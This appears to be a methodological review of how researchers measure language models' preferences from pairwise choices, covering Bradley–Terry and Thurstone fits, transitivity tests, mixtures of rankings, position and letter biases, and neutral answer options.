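Accuracy on winners can hide a very poor fit. Suppose researchers collect the same number of answers for each pair in the example and observe 80% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 55% for A over C. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores predict about 65%, 55% and 70%. Every prediction is off by about 15 points, but the accuracy is 100% because the predicted and observed rates are all above 50%. High accuracy shows that the majority answers mostly follow one order, but it is weak evidence that the fitted distances between policies are right. Researchers need those distances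 to measure how far a model leans toward one side.

In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) also measured the coherence of a model's choices by accuracy in predicting winners, using 144 educational scenarios. He had ten answers for each of the 10,296 pairs, enough to compare predicted and observed probabilities directly. The comparison could be an average of the squared differences between them, which penalizes a prediction of 90% when the observed figure is 55%.

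Chawla and colleagues compared a single Bradley–Terry ranking with a mixture of up to five rankings, using seven open models and four tasks. They held out whole pairs and fitted both to the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the held-out probabilities at least as well as the single ranking. Its advantage was largest for moral dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

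They also tested whether any single ranking with random noise could explain the answers, and rejected this in nearly all cases. But the test assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that A must beat C at least as often as the higher of the other two percentages, 80% in the example. The paper attributes this property to all Thurstone models, but it can fail when options have different spreads. The test is therefore evidence against Bradley–Terry and against Thurstone with equal spreads, but not necessarily against the version that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

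Separate spreads can also make inconsistency harder to notice. If a policy wins and loses erratically, the fitting procedure can give it a large spread, which moves all predictions about it toward 50%. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) instead gives all 500 of its items the same spread. It also reports a decisiveness score, which is 0 for a model that is ambivalent about everything and 1 for a model that always follows a fixed ranking. Reporting decisiveness separately makes it easier to distinguish a model with weak preferences from one with inconsistent preferences.

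### Easy pairs and the right baseline

Any ranking that is roughly right will predict the easy pairs. Suppose a model sorts 136 policies into six equal groups, from best to worst. It always chooses the policy in the better group, and chooses arbitrarily when both policies are in the same group. About 84% of all pairs involve two different groups, and the fitted ranking can predict all of these. It will also predict about half of the remaining 16% by chance, so it will be right on about 92% of all pairs.

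This is almost exactly the figure that Zhou and Ackerman reported for 136 policies when they tested on a random 5% of all pairs. Their models may well have finer preferences than this and make errors elsewhere, but the average accuracy can't show whether they do. Accuracy on pairs with similar fitted utilities would be more informative.

For political questions, a crude partisan rule would be a better baseline than the 50% accuracy of a coin toss, which researchers often use. One such rule is to choose the left's policy whenever the two policies come from different sides. If a model followed this rule and chose arbitrarily between policies from the same side, the rule would predict about 75% of its choices, given equal numbers of policies from each side. A fitted ranking has to beat 75% to show that the model distinguishes among policies within each side. The 92% in the replication is well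 above that, which suggests that the models do more than sort policies into left and right.

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) show in *Incoherent Values?* how much the baseline matters. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and varied one property of each to write seven versions, from least to most desirable. They then compared every version with the same 30 statements, using 16 configurations of recent models. If a model has coherent values, improving an outcome should never make the model less likely to choose it over the same statement.

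Ajavi and colleagues first tested whether the level of an outcome helped to predict held-out choices. They measured how often a fitted formula ranked a random case in which the model chose the outcome above a random case in which it didn't. The formula scored 91.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the levels so that they carried no information, the formula still scored 66.4%, because the model favored some of the 30 statements at any level. More than a third of the improvement over guessing therefore did not come from the levels.

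Despite this good prediction, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences never went down. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, but they didn't apply that order consistently when comparing each version with something else.

The 59.5% pass rate sounds worse than it is, because one small dip at any step makes a sequence fail. If each of the six steps had an independent 92% chance of not going down, about 60% of sequences would pass. But a sequence also passes if the model's choice never changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning on, and its average choices hardly varied with the level of the outcome, so its score may partly reflect insensitivity to the improvements.

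Ajavi and colleagues also found no steady improvement with scale. With reasoning off, 25.3% of sequences passed for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for the larger Mini and 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4. These models are all from one family, and developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Mazeika and colleagues found their trend across a much wider range of sizes, up to 405 billion parameters. Both findings could be right if consistency improves greatly between very small and large models and then levels off.

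### What averaging removes

An averaged choice probability can hide large differences in how a model answers different prompts. Suppose a model chooses a carbon tax over vouchers 55% of the time. That rate might hold in both orders, or the model might choose the tax every time it comes first and only 10% of the time when it comes second. The fitting procedure treats these patterns as the same because both average to 55%.

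In an extreme case, averaging can make completely inconsistent answers fit perfectly. Suppose a language model compares policies A, B and C in pairs and always picks the first option. If the researcher shows A before B, B before C, and C before A, the answers form a cycle. Reversing each pair produces the opposite cycle. Averaged over both orders, every choice probability is 50%, which Thurstone's model can match exactly by giving the three policies equal utilities.

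Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging on the grounds that models express indifference by always picking the same letter, and they found that averaging improved held-out accuracy. Even if they are right, the fitted utilities describe an average over prompts, while a user sees the answer to one prompt.

Averaging can also create inconsistency, because two different consistent rankings can combine into a cycle. Chawla and colleagues checked for this by analyzing each wording and order separately, and still found significant violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Another useful test would be to fit a ranking to the answers with the options in one order and use it to predict the answers in the other. For the model that always picks the first option, these predictions would be no better than chance, although a ranking fits its averaged answers perfectly.

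## When answers form cycles

A model can have consistent preferences even when its answers form a cycle. It may have a single ranking but have answered too few times for that ranking to show. It may also switch between several rankings, each of them consistent. However, it may instead make choices that no ranking or combination of rankings could produce. Choice probabilities can often distinguish these three cases.

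### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Suppose, as before, that a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. Stochastic transitivity sets a minimum for how often it should choose A over C, and the minimum depends on the version:

- Weak: at least 50%.
- Moderate: at least the smaller of the two percentages, here 70%.
- Strong: at least the larger of the two, here 80%.

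A rate of 85% satisfies all three versions of transitivity, 75% fails only the strong version, and 60% satisfies only the weak version. A rate of 40% fails all three, so the majority answers form a cycle.

Weak transitivity holds when some ranking, possibly with ties, agrees with every majority answer. Strong transitivity follows from any model in which a choice probability depends only on the difference between two scores, such as Bradley–Terry. Moderate transitivity holds in models that divide the utility difference by a measure of how dissimilar the two options are, which makes unlike options harder to compare. He and Natenzon prove that moderate transitivity is the only restriction these models place on choice probabilities.

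### Cycles from too few answers

Suppose a model's true choice probabilities are 55% for A over B, 55% for B over C and 60% for A over C. These probabilities satisfy even strong transitivity. Yet a researcher who asks each question 11 times and records the majority answer will find a cycle about 20% of the time. With 101 answers per question, this falls to about 4%. If the model is exactly indifferent among the three options, more answers don't help, because each majority is effectively a coin toss and the three will form a cycle 25% of the time.

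This problem affected the best-known evidence that people choose in cycles. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered students pairs drawn from five gambles, which ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Someone who took the larger prize whenever the chances were nearly equal, and the better chance whenever they differed a lot, would choose in a cycle. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept eight who seemed prone to cycles, and gave each of them all ten pairs 20 times. For several of them, the gambles they chose most often in each pair formed a cycle. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, report that a 1985 reanalysis with more suitable statistics found only one of Tversky's violations to be significant. They add that forced choice encourages false cycles, because people who are indifferent may pick each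 option about half the time.

Counting cycles is also a poor way to measure how far answers depart from a ranking. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, a chooser ranks 102 options and departs from the ranking in one answer. That answer creates one cycle if it compares options two places apart, but 100 if it compares the top and bottom options.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless recommends the coefficient of consistency, which is based on counting cyclic triads. It equals 1 when there are none and 0 when there are as many as possible. In a large set of forced choices, at most about a quarter of triads can be cyclic, which is also the rate expected if every choice were a coin toss. The coefficient is therefore roughly 1 minus four times the share of cyclic triads, so a share of 5% gives a score of about 0.8.

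The researchers measure both how consistent a model's answers are within a run and how well its rankings from separate runs agree, because either can be high without the other. A program that generates a new ranking for each run never produces a cycle, but its rankings don't agree between runs, while one that repeats the same contradictory answers produces the same cycles each time. When the researchers asked three models to prioritize homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment, Llama was the most consistent within a run and Qwen's rankings agreed best between runs.

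Researchers need a statistical test of the whole set of answers to find out whether cycles are more common than chance would produce. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, observe that studies rarely check the transitivity assumption behind models like Bradley–Terry, although violations are common. For a fixed number of items, their tests detect cyclical preferences considerably better than the classical test, which counts cyclic triads.

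### Consistent rankings that combine into a cycle

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority votes can form a cycle even when each voter's preferences are consistent. The same can happen with a single chooser who uses different rankings at different times. Suppose a model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. A is above B in two of the three rankings, as is B above C and C above A, so the model makes each of these choices two thirds of the time. Its majority answers therefore form a cycle, even though every single answer follows a ranking.

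Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a dissertation adviser who meets a student three times a week and lets him suggest two venues for each meeting. She always picks the one closer to where she is teaching that day. Because she teaches in three different buildings, her choices over many weeks form a cycle, even though ranking the venues by distance on any one day cannot produce one. A language model's answers could form a cycle in a similar way if it ranked policies by their effect on emissions in a third of its answers, by cost in another third, and by popularity in the rest.

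A majority cycle requires at least three rankings. With only two, the one with the larger share decides every pair on which they disagree, so the majority answers follow it. A mixture can therefore produce the same majority answers as a single ranking. Suppose a model uses a left-wing ranking 60% of the time and its exact reverse 40% of the time. In every pair, it will choose the left-wing ranking's preferred policy 60% of the time, so its answers will satisfy even strong transitivity.

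Mixtures can't produce every pattern, however. Consider the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Any single ranking satisfies at most two of them, because all three together would be a cycle. Under a mixture, the probability of each statement is the total share of the rankings that satisfy it. Adding the three probabilities therefore counts each ranking's share at most twice. Since the shares add up to 1,

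P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

A ranking can satisfy at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so under any mixture of rankings their probabilities sum to at most 2. This limit is called the triangle inequality. If a model makes each of these three choices 90% of the time, the sum is 2.7, and no mixture of rankings can explain its choices. The same is true whenever all three majorities in a cycle exceed two thirds. In a cycle of four options, a ranking can satisfy at most three of the four statements, so the threshold rises to 75%.

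The inequality can also fail when there is no majority cycle. If a model draws a ranking for each answer, and A is above B in 90% of draws and B is above C in 90%, then A must be above C in at least 80%. If the model chooses A over C only 70% of the time, these answers can't come from a mixture of rankings, even though the majority answers fit the ranking ABC. The model could still have that single ranking and make more mistakes on some pairs than on others.

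| A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | One ranking with errors | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 45% | 1.95 | Possible | Possible |
| 67% | 67% | 67% | 2.00 | Impossible | Possible |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 2.10 | Possible | Impossible |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 2.70 | Impossible | Impossible |

The table assumes that errors affect fewer than half of the answers to any question and that the percentages are exact. With ten answers per question, three observed rates of 70% add up to 2.1, which is above the limit of 2 for a mixture, but the standard error of that sum is about 0.25, so they are no evidence against a mixture. Three rates of 90% from the same number of answers would be strong evidence. Satisfying the triangle inequality for every triad is necessary for a mixture, but it is sufficient only with five or fewer options.

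When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students, only one violated it significantly. They repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. One student violated the inequality, in two of the three sets. In simulations, the test detected about 77% of randomly chosen alternatives to a mixture, so it was strong enough to find violations.

Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals violated weak transitivity in predictable ways. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because a mixture of rankings can also violate weak transitivity, but they explain the violations differently. In their model, people compare gambles one attribute at a time, which can produce cycles even if they never switch between rankings.

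Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, notes that the mixture test assumes a new random draw from the rankings for each choice. A person might instead keep one ranking for a whole session or remember earlier answers. A language model's answers are independent when it receives each question in a separate call.

### Two tests of language models

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* tested ten versions of Llama on five sets of five gambles, including Tversky's and some newer ones. The researchers wrote the questions in six formats, showed each pair in both orders and used ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in all. They then used Bayes factors to compare weak transitivity and a mixture of rankings, each with an unrestricted model that allowed any choice probabilities. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis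 predicts the data than another.

Of the 600 Bayes factors, 11 were substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against a mixture and one against weak transitivity. Seven of the 11 came from one model, the small instruction-tuned version of Llama 3. Six occurred in the format that gave chances as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize, although the other formats described the same gambles.

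The mixture fitted best for most of the Llama versions. This is weaker evidence of several rankings than it sounds, because complete indifference could also look like strong support for a mixture. A narrow hypothesis gets a higher Bayes factor than a broad one if the data fall well within both. With five options, about 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy weak transitivity and about 5% are compatible with a mixture. A model that chose each gamble half the time would fall at the center of the region that mixtures allow, so its Bayes factor for a mixture could approach 20, while its factor for weak transitivity would be close to 1.

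*Do large language models rank moral values?* avoided sampling noise by reading the probability of each answer from the model. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, judged which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty. The researchers used six levels of severity and presented the acts in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities per model and 60 sets in total.

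A single ranking agreed with all the majority choices in 36 of the 60 sets, or 60%. If coin tosses decided each choice, this would happen only 0.24% of the time. In 8 sets, the model also followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. Only 13 sets, or 22%, were compatible with a mixture of rankings. The paper concludes that when choices are transitive, a single ranking usually explains them better than several.

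The comparison is somewhat biased against mixtures, however, because with exact probabilities even a tiny discrepancy rules one out. A model that chooses A over B and B over C 99.9% of the time must choose A over C at least 99.8% of the time to be compatible with a mixture. A model that chooses A over C only 99% of the time fails, although hardly anyone would call its preferences inconsistent. The low pass rate may partly reflect how decisive some models are.

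The models also had to answer without reasoning first, because the method reads the probability of the first token. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues in which models that used more reasoning satisfied the standard axioms better. Some of the remaining cycles might therefore disappear if the models could reason before answering.

### The evidence for several rankings

Chawla and colleagues make the most detailed case that language models use a mixture of rankings. They tested seven open models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. In each of four tasks, a model compared every pair of 50 items:

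- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should hit, based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars
- which of two U.S. cities has more people
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

None of the tasks concerned policy. The researchers presented each pair in four wordings and both orders, repeated every version several times, and labeled the options with random letters.

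They first checked whether a single ranking with noise could explain the answers. They calculated the average share of comparisons each item won and sorted the items by this average. In every triad, they measured how far the top item's win rate against the bottom item fell short of what strong transitivity requires. They then fitted a curve that predicted each pair's choice probability from the gap between the two items' averages, and simulated 1,000 data sets from it. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases.

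The excess shortfall remained within each combination of wording and order. In the car dilemmas, its typical size ranged from about 2.6 percentage points per triad for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was only 0.02 points, but still statistically significant.

The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings. Because models sometimes refuse such questions or state that they are picking at random, each ranking also had its own rate of coin tosses. To summarize the result, they calculated an effective number of rankings from the estimated shares w:

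effective number = exp(−Σ w ln w).

Two rankings with equal shares give exactly 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
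| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

*The fitting procedure did not converge properly.

In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well and five less reliably. The figures near five are therefore uncertain, and they are also close to the maximum the method allowed.

Human answers to the car dilemmas are a useful comparison because they come from many people, who presumably disagree. The method found three rankings in these answers. The largest, with a 59% share, favored sparing children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favored sparing doctors and executives. The single ranking for Gemma 4 31B resembled the 59% ranking. The two rankings for Gemma 3 12B were harder to interpret. One favored sparing pregnant women but sacrificing children in strollers.

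### Whether a mixture explains the violations

Chawla and colleagues' first test can't rule out Thurstone's model with separate spreads, because that model can violate strong transitivity. Suppose A has an average utility of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2, B has 0.5 and 0.2, and C has 0 and 0.2. Then:

- A beats B 52% of the time.
- B beats C 96% of the time.
- A beats C 62% of the time.

Strong transitivity would require A to beat C at least 96% of the time. The average utilities still rank the three options in one order, and the majority answers match it. B almost always beats C because the utilities of both vary little, while A's utility varies so much that it sometimes falls below both.

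When one option has a large spread, the answers can also look as if they came from several different rankings. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest U.S. city, third in two rankings with a combined share of 41%, but 41st in its main ranking. Violations of strong transitivity were more than twice as common in triads that included Denver as in the data overall. A single ranking in which only Denver had a very large spread might account for much of this. Chawla and colleagues compared the mixture only with Bradley–Terry rankings, with and without coin tosses. A Thurstone model with a separate spread for each option would have been a stronger comparison.

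Some of the paper's results are hard to explain by giving each option its own spread. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. This cycle violates weak transitivity, which Thurstone's model with independent draws always satisfies. However, the paper presents the cycle as an example, and its table of results for fixed wordings and orders reports only strong transitivity and the Bradley–Terry rule that odds multiply. A better test would be to count violations of weak transitivity beyond those expected from sampling noise.

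The mixture also leaves many violations unexplained. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the effective number of rankings was 1.00, yet in all eight the answers violated strong transitivity more often than simulations of a single ranking did. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the typical excess was 7.7 percentage points. If several rankings had caused these violations, the method should have found more than one. The violations must have had another cause, such as different spreads or effects specific to particular pairs.

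The letter labels may produce one such effect. According to the paper's pseudocode, the program drew two random letters for each pair and kept them through every wording and order. A model biased toward certain letters would then deviate from its ranking in the same direction in all eight versions of a question. The deviations would differ from pair to pair, so no single ranking could explain them. The researchers discuss repeating the test with fixed labels but didn't do so.

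City populations have a true order, so a model that violates strong transitivity when comparing them is presumably mistaken or unsure about some cities. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and contrast it with plural values in the moral task. But the statistical pattern is the same in both tasks, and the researchers could tell confusion from plural values only because the city task has correct answers. Policy questions have no answer key, so if a model appeared to have three rankings of policies, the cause could be three sets of values or uncertainty about what some of the policies would do.

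### Rankings or contexts

An apparent mixture could also come from the prompts. Two of the four wordings in Chawla and colleagues' study gave the model a role, such as professional comedian, and a model might have one ranking in that role and another without it. The researchers checked for violations within each wording but estimated the number of rankings from answers pooled across all four. Some of the rankings in the table may therefore result from differences in wording.

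*Do large language models rank moral values?* shows how easily pooling answers can make them look consistent. If every context has its own ranking, the average over contexts is by definition a mixture of rankings, so averaging can create a fit to a mixture but never destroy one. Averaging each model's 12 sets of answers made four of the five models compatible with both a mixture and a single ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the 12 original sets.

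Pairwise data can't identify the rankings in a mixture without further assumptions. An equal mixture of the rankings ABC and CBA produces a 50% choice probability for every pair, but so would an equal mixture of ACB and BCA, or a coin toss for each answer. Chawla and colleagues can estimate separate rankings because they assume that each has the Bradley–Terry form, and they acknowledge that nothing outside the fit has confirmed that the rankings exist.

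A model that answers with a single token has no obvious point at which to select a ranking, because the only random step is the draw of the answer. A mixture of rankings may still describe its choice probabilities accurately, but the model doesn't first pick a ranking and then apply it. A reasoning model writes text before it answers, and random draws early in that text could lead it to focus on cost in one answer and on fairness in another. DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo 3, which both reason before answering, had the highest effective numbers in the study, at 4.89 and 4.86, but Qwen 2.5, which doesn't, still reached 4.48.

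Researchers could test whether a model settles on a ranking as it reasons by saving several pieces of reasoning it wrote while comparing a carbon tax with vouchers, then adding to each a question about two other policies, such as ending the death penalty and building a border wall. If the reasoning had settled on a ranking, the answers to the new question should depend on which piece of reasoning came before it. The new question needs policies that haven't yet appeared, because otherwise the model might just stay consistent with the answer it had already given.

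A second experiment could test whether the rankings persist across prompts. Researchers would write the same policy questions in perhaps 20 wordings and fit a mixture of rankings to the answers from ten of them. For the remaining wordings, they would re-estimate only the share of each ranking, using some of the pairs, and then predict the answers to the other pairs. The predictions should be accurate if the model has a few lasting rankings and fail if each wording produces its own.

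Until someone runs such experiments on policies, the rate of cycles gives a rough limit on how much mixing there can be. If a model used Condorcet's three rankings in equal shares, one answer to each of the three questions would form a cycle a third of the time. With a 60–40 mixture of a ranking and its reverse, the rate would be 24%. Mazeika and colleagues found a rate under 1% in their largest models, for outcomes that included policies, so those models can't have been switching between very different rankings on most triads. But most triads in a large random sample contain options that are far apart, so a model could have a low overall rate and still often switch its order of policies that it ranks close together.

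## Ties, refusals and the option shown first

A forced choice can hide a tie, a pair the model has no basis for comparing, or a trained reluctance to take sides, because the model must answer with a letter every time.

### Different ways to have no preference

A chooser is indifferent between two options when it rates them as equally good. The options are incomparable when it rates neither above the other and doesn't rate them as equal either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with Joseph Raz's example of choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Refusal is different from both, because a model may rank every policy on a list and still decline to choose if its developer trained it to stay out of politics.

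In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) trace the first two cases to the reasons behind a choice. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or 1,000 strangers has strong reasons on both sides, but has no reason on either side when the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. The Bradley–Terry model reduces all these reasons to one difference in score, so it treats both cases as near-ties with noisy answers.

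A forced choice can also make a tie look like a firm preference, because something irrelevant, such as which description is longer, may lead the model to give the same answer every time. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly only if the chooser's preferences are complete.

Refusals can look like preferences too. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of starting its reply with "I'd rather not say", a 0.9% chance of answering "A" and a 0.1% chance of answering "B". A researcher who compares only the two letters would record a 90% preference for the first option. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites experiments in which the option with the highest first-token probability often differed from the answer the model then wrote out. Discarding refusals avoids this error, but if a model answers most questions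 about roads and few about abortion, its fitted ranking will contain little information about its preferences on abortion.

Economists can observe indifference by letting people choose more than one option. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, showed 138 people menus of two to four gift-card bundles and let them select as many as they liked from each. One randomly drawn menu determined the reward. Anyone who had selected everything on it received a random item from it, so selecting everything was risky for anyone who preferred one bundle. On two-option menus, people chose both 16% of the time. The choices of 100 participants came close to maximizing a utility, and 83% of them were indifferent between at least two bundles. A forced choice would have recorded each of these ties as a preference. A gift card is no incentive for a language model, but a prompt can still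 offer "both are equally good" as an answer.

### The small-improvement test

The child in the earlier example still couldn't choose between a bicycle and a pony when the bicycle came with a bell. Raz similarly argues that the two careers in his example aren't equally good, because if they were, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one. R. Duncan Luce published a version of this argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

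Researchers could run this test on a model that splits its answers evenly between a carbon tax and vouchers. They would first write a slightly improved carbon tax, perhaps one with simpler paperwork, and check that the model nearly always chooses it over the original. Then they would ask the model to choose between the improved tax and vouchers. An indifferent model should now choose the improved tax nearly every time, so a model that still splits its answers evenly wasn't indifferent.

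In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) describe a person who always chooses y over z, but chooses x half the time against each of them. Random choice among ties can't explain this if the person's preferences are complete and transitive, because x would have to tie with both y and z even though y is strictly better than z. They conclude that the person is more plausibly indecisive between x and each of the others.

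Ok and Tserenjigmid also use a more general criterion that doesn't require writing new options. If a chooser is indifferent between two options, both should fare the same against everything else. Researchers could therefore take a tied pair from a long list of policies and compare how often the model chooses each one over the others. Suppose it always chooses the tax over a border wall but chooses vouchers over the wall only 60% of the time. The tax and vouchers are then not interchangeable for the model, even if it splits evenly between them. But the criterion depends on whether an option always wins, and a model sampled at a temperature of 1 may never choose anything 100% of the time, so a study would need to count some lower rate, such as 95%, as always winning.

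Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement test establishes. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that it can't distinguish incomparable options from options whose comparison is indeterminate because "better than" is vague. Ruth Chang argues that such options can be comparable, since they may be "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. These disputes matter less for fitting a ranking, because a utility scale allows only higher, lower and equal, so the pair has no definite place on it under any of these views.

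Refusal is a bigger problem for the test. A model trained to avoid partisan disputes might readily choose the better designed of two carbon taxes but answer arbitrarily when asked to choose between a carbon tax and vouchers. Its answers would look the same as those of a model that found the two policies incomparable. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to let the model decline to answer.

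Ajavi and colleagues' study, which compared seven versions of each outcome with a fixed set of statements, comes close to a small-improvement test. But the researchers didn't start from tied pairs, and most choices were decisive, with win rates near 0 or 100%. When one option is far ahead, a small improvement to either shouldn't change the choice. The results still differed widely by topic. With reasoning off, improvements never made the outcome less popular in 68% of sequences about life and species, compared with 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. The researchers suggest that models reproduce real disagreement in their training data. If so, improvements are likely to make disputed policies less popular in some cases too, although incomparability is only one possible cause.

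### Whether "always A" means indifference

The best evidence that position effects reflect indifference comes from an appendix to *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and various sums of money, presenting each pair in both orders.

| Sum offered | Money shown first | Car shown first |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | "B" (car) | "A" (car) |
| $3,000 | "A" (money) | "A" (car) |
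| $10,000 | "A" (money) | "B" (money) |

At $3,000 the model answered "A" regardless of which option was labeled "A", but at the other two sums it chose the same option in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the switch in choice at $3,000 as indifference, so they average the answers from the two orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar pattern but favored "B".

The example shows that a position effect can coexist with sensible preferences. It doesn't show that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000, because the sums tested are too far apart. Someone who found a car and $3,000 hard to compare would probably also take $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Offering $3,100 would be more informative, because a model that is indifferent at $3,000 should take $3,100 over the car in both orders. If the model answers "A" in both orders at every sum from $2,500 to $4,000, those can't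 all be ties, because $2,500 and $4,000 would then be equally good.

A constant preference for the letter "A" could also produce the whole table. Suppose the model's score for option x exceeds its score for y by d, and the letter "A" adds a bonus of b. At a temperature of 1, the log odds of answering "A" are then

- b + d when x is shown first
- b − d when y is shown first.

At temperature 0, the model answers "A" in both orders whenever the bonus b is larger than the size of d. A model that does this may still have a preference that is too weak to overcome the bonus.

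Suppose the preference for x adds d = 1 to the log odds of choosing x, and being shown first adds b = 2 to the log odds of choosing either option. At a temperature of 1, the model would choose x 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, for an average of 61%. Without the bonus for coming first, it would choose x 73% of the time. Averaging the percentages therefore preserves the direction of the preference but understates its strength. A researcher who can read the exact probabilities can avoid this by averaging the log odds of x across the two orders, which gives d.

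Averaging the orders markedly improved held-out accuracy across many models, but the fit should improve under either explanation, because averaging removes most of the bonus whether or not the model is indifferent. A better test would be to measure the position effect on pairs where the model has a strong preference. A constant bonus would shift the log odds by the same amount there, while a habit reserved for ties would have no effect. Mazeika and colleagues show the distribution of letters only for pairs without a strong preference, where both explanations predict the same result.

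Some of these "position effects" may be caused by the option letters. *From Retrieval to Weights* cites experiments that traced the bias to the letters rather than the order of the options. In the car example, "A" always came first, so we can't tell from the answers whether the letter or the order caused the bias. Showing "B" before "A" in half the prompts would make it possible to separate the two effects.

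If position effects indicate indifference, ties should be transitive. A model that ties a carbon tax with vouchers, and vouchers with a minimum-wage increase, should also tie the tax with the increase. Researchers could test this in existing data by taking triads in which presentation order decides two of the three answers and checking whether it also decides the third. If the policies are incomparable instead, there is no reason to expect a tie in the third pair.

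### Adding a neutral answer

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested what happens when the format allows indifference. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues asked the same model whether it would rather save a person from one country or another. They used all pairs of 11 countries in both orders, with three trials each and a temperature of 1.

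In one version, the model answered on a five-point scale from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B", with "No preference" in the middle. It chose the midpoint in every comparison, so every country received the same score. In the other version, which removed the midpoint and kept the other four options, the model's answers produced a hierarchy of countries.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers are largely a product of the format. On this reading, GPT-4o values the lives equally, and when it can't express that, its choice depends on some weak association with the countries' names, which could be consistent enough to create a ranking. Alternatively, the ranking may be real, and "No preference" may be a trained answer that hides it. Developers have good reason to train a model to call all lives equally valuable, and a model could learn to give that answer while other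 parts of its behavior still favored some countries.

Unequal numbers of lives would help separate the readings. In a choice between one person from Pakistan and two from the United States, a model that values lives equally has a clear reason to save the two, so it has no tie to break. If GPT-4o chose the one person in both orders, a weak association would be a poor explanation.

Mazeika and colleagues did vary the numbers, and they report, for example, that GPT-4o would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. But they derived these exchange rates from fitted curves in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. If U = a ln N + b, with the same a for two groups, the exchange rate between them is

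e^((b₁ − b₂)/a).

If the b's differ by 0.23, the exchange rate is about 1.3 when a is 1, but about 10 when a is 0.1. So a small bias can produce an extreme exchange rate when a model's answers depend little on the number of lives. The raw answers to questions like "one or two?" would be stronger evidence than the rates.

Another approach is to add a neutral answer and check whether the ranking survives. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) did this for preferences over sources, testing which type of source a model follows when two sources contradict each other. It added the option "Can't be answered" and compared the probabilities of the other two answers. All 13 models still had transitive preferences, and 11 had the same hierarchy as under forced choice. The same method could be applied to countries, because a model that prints "No preference" every time may still give the other answers small but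 unequal probabilities. If those probabilities produced the same hierarchy as forced choice, the lack of a neutral answer could not have created that hierarchy.

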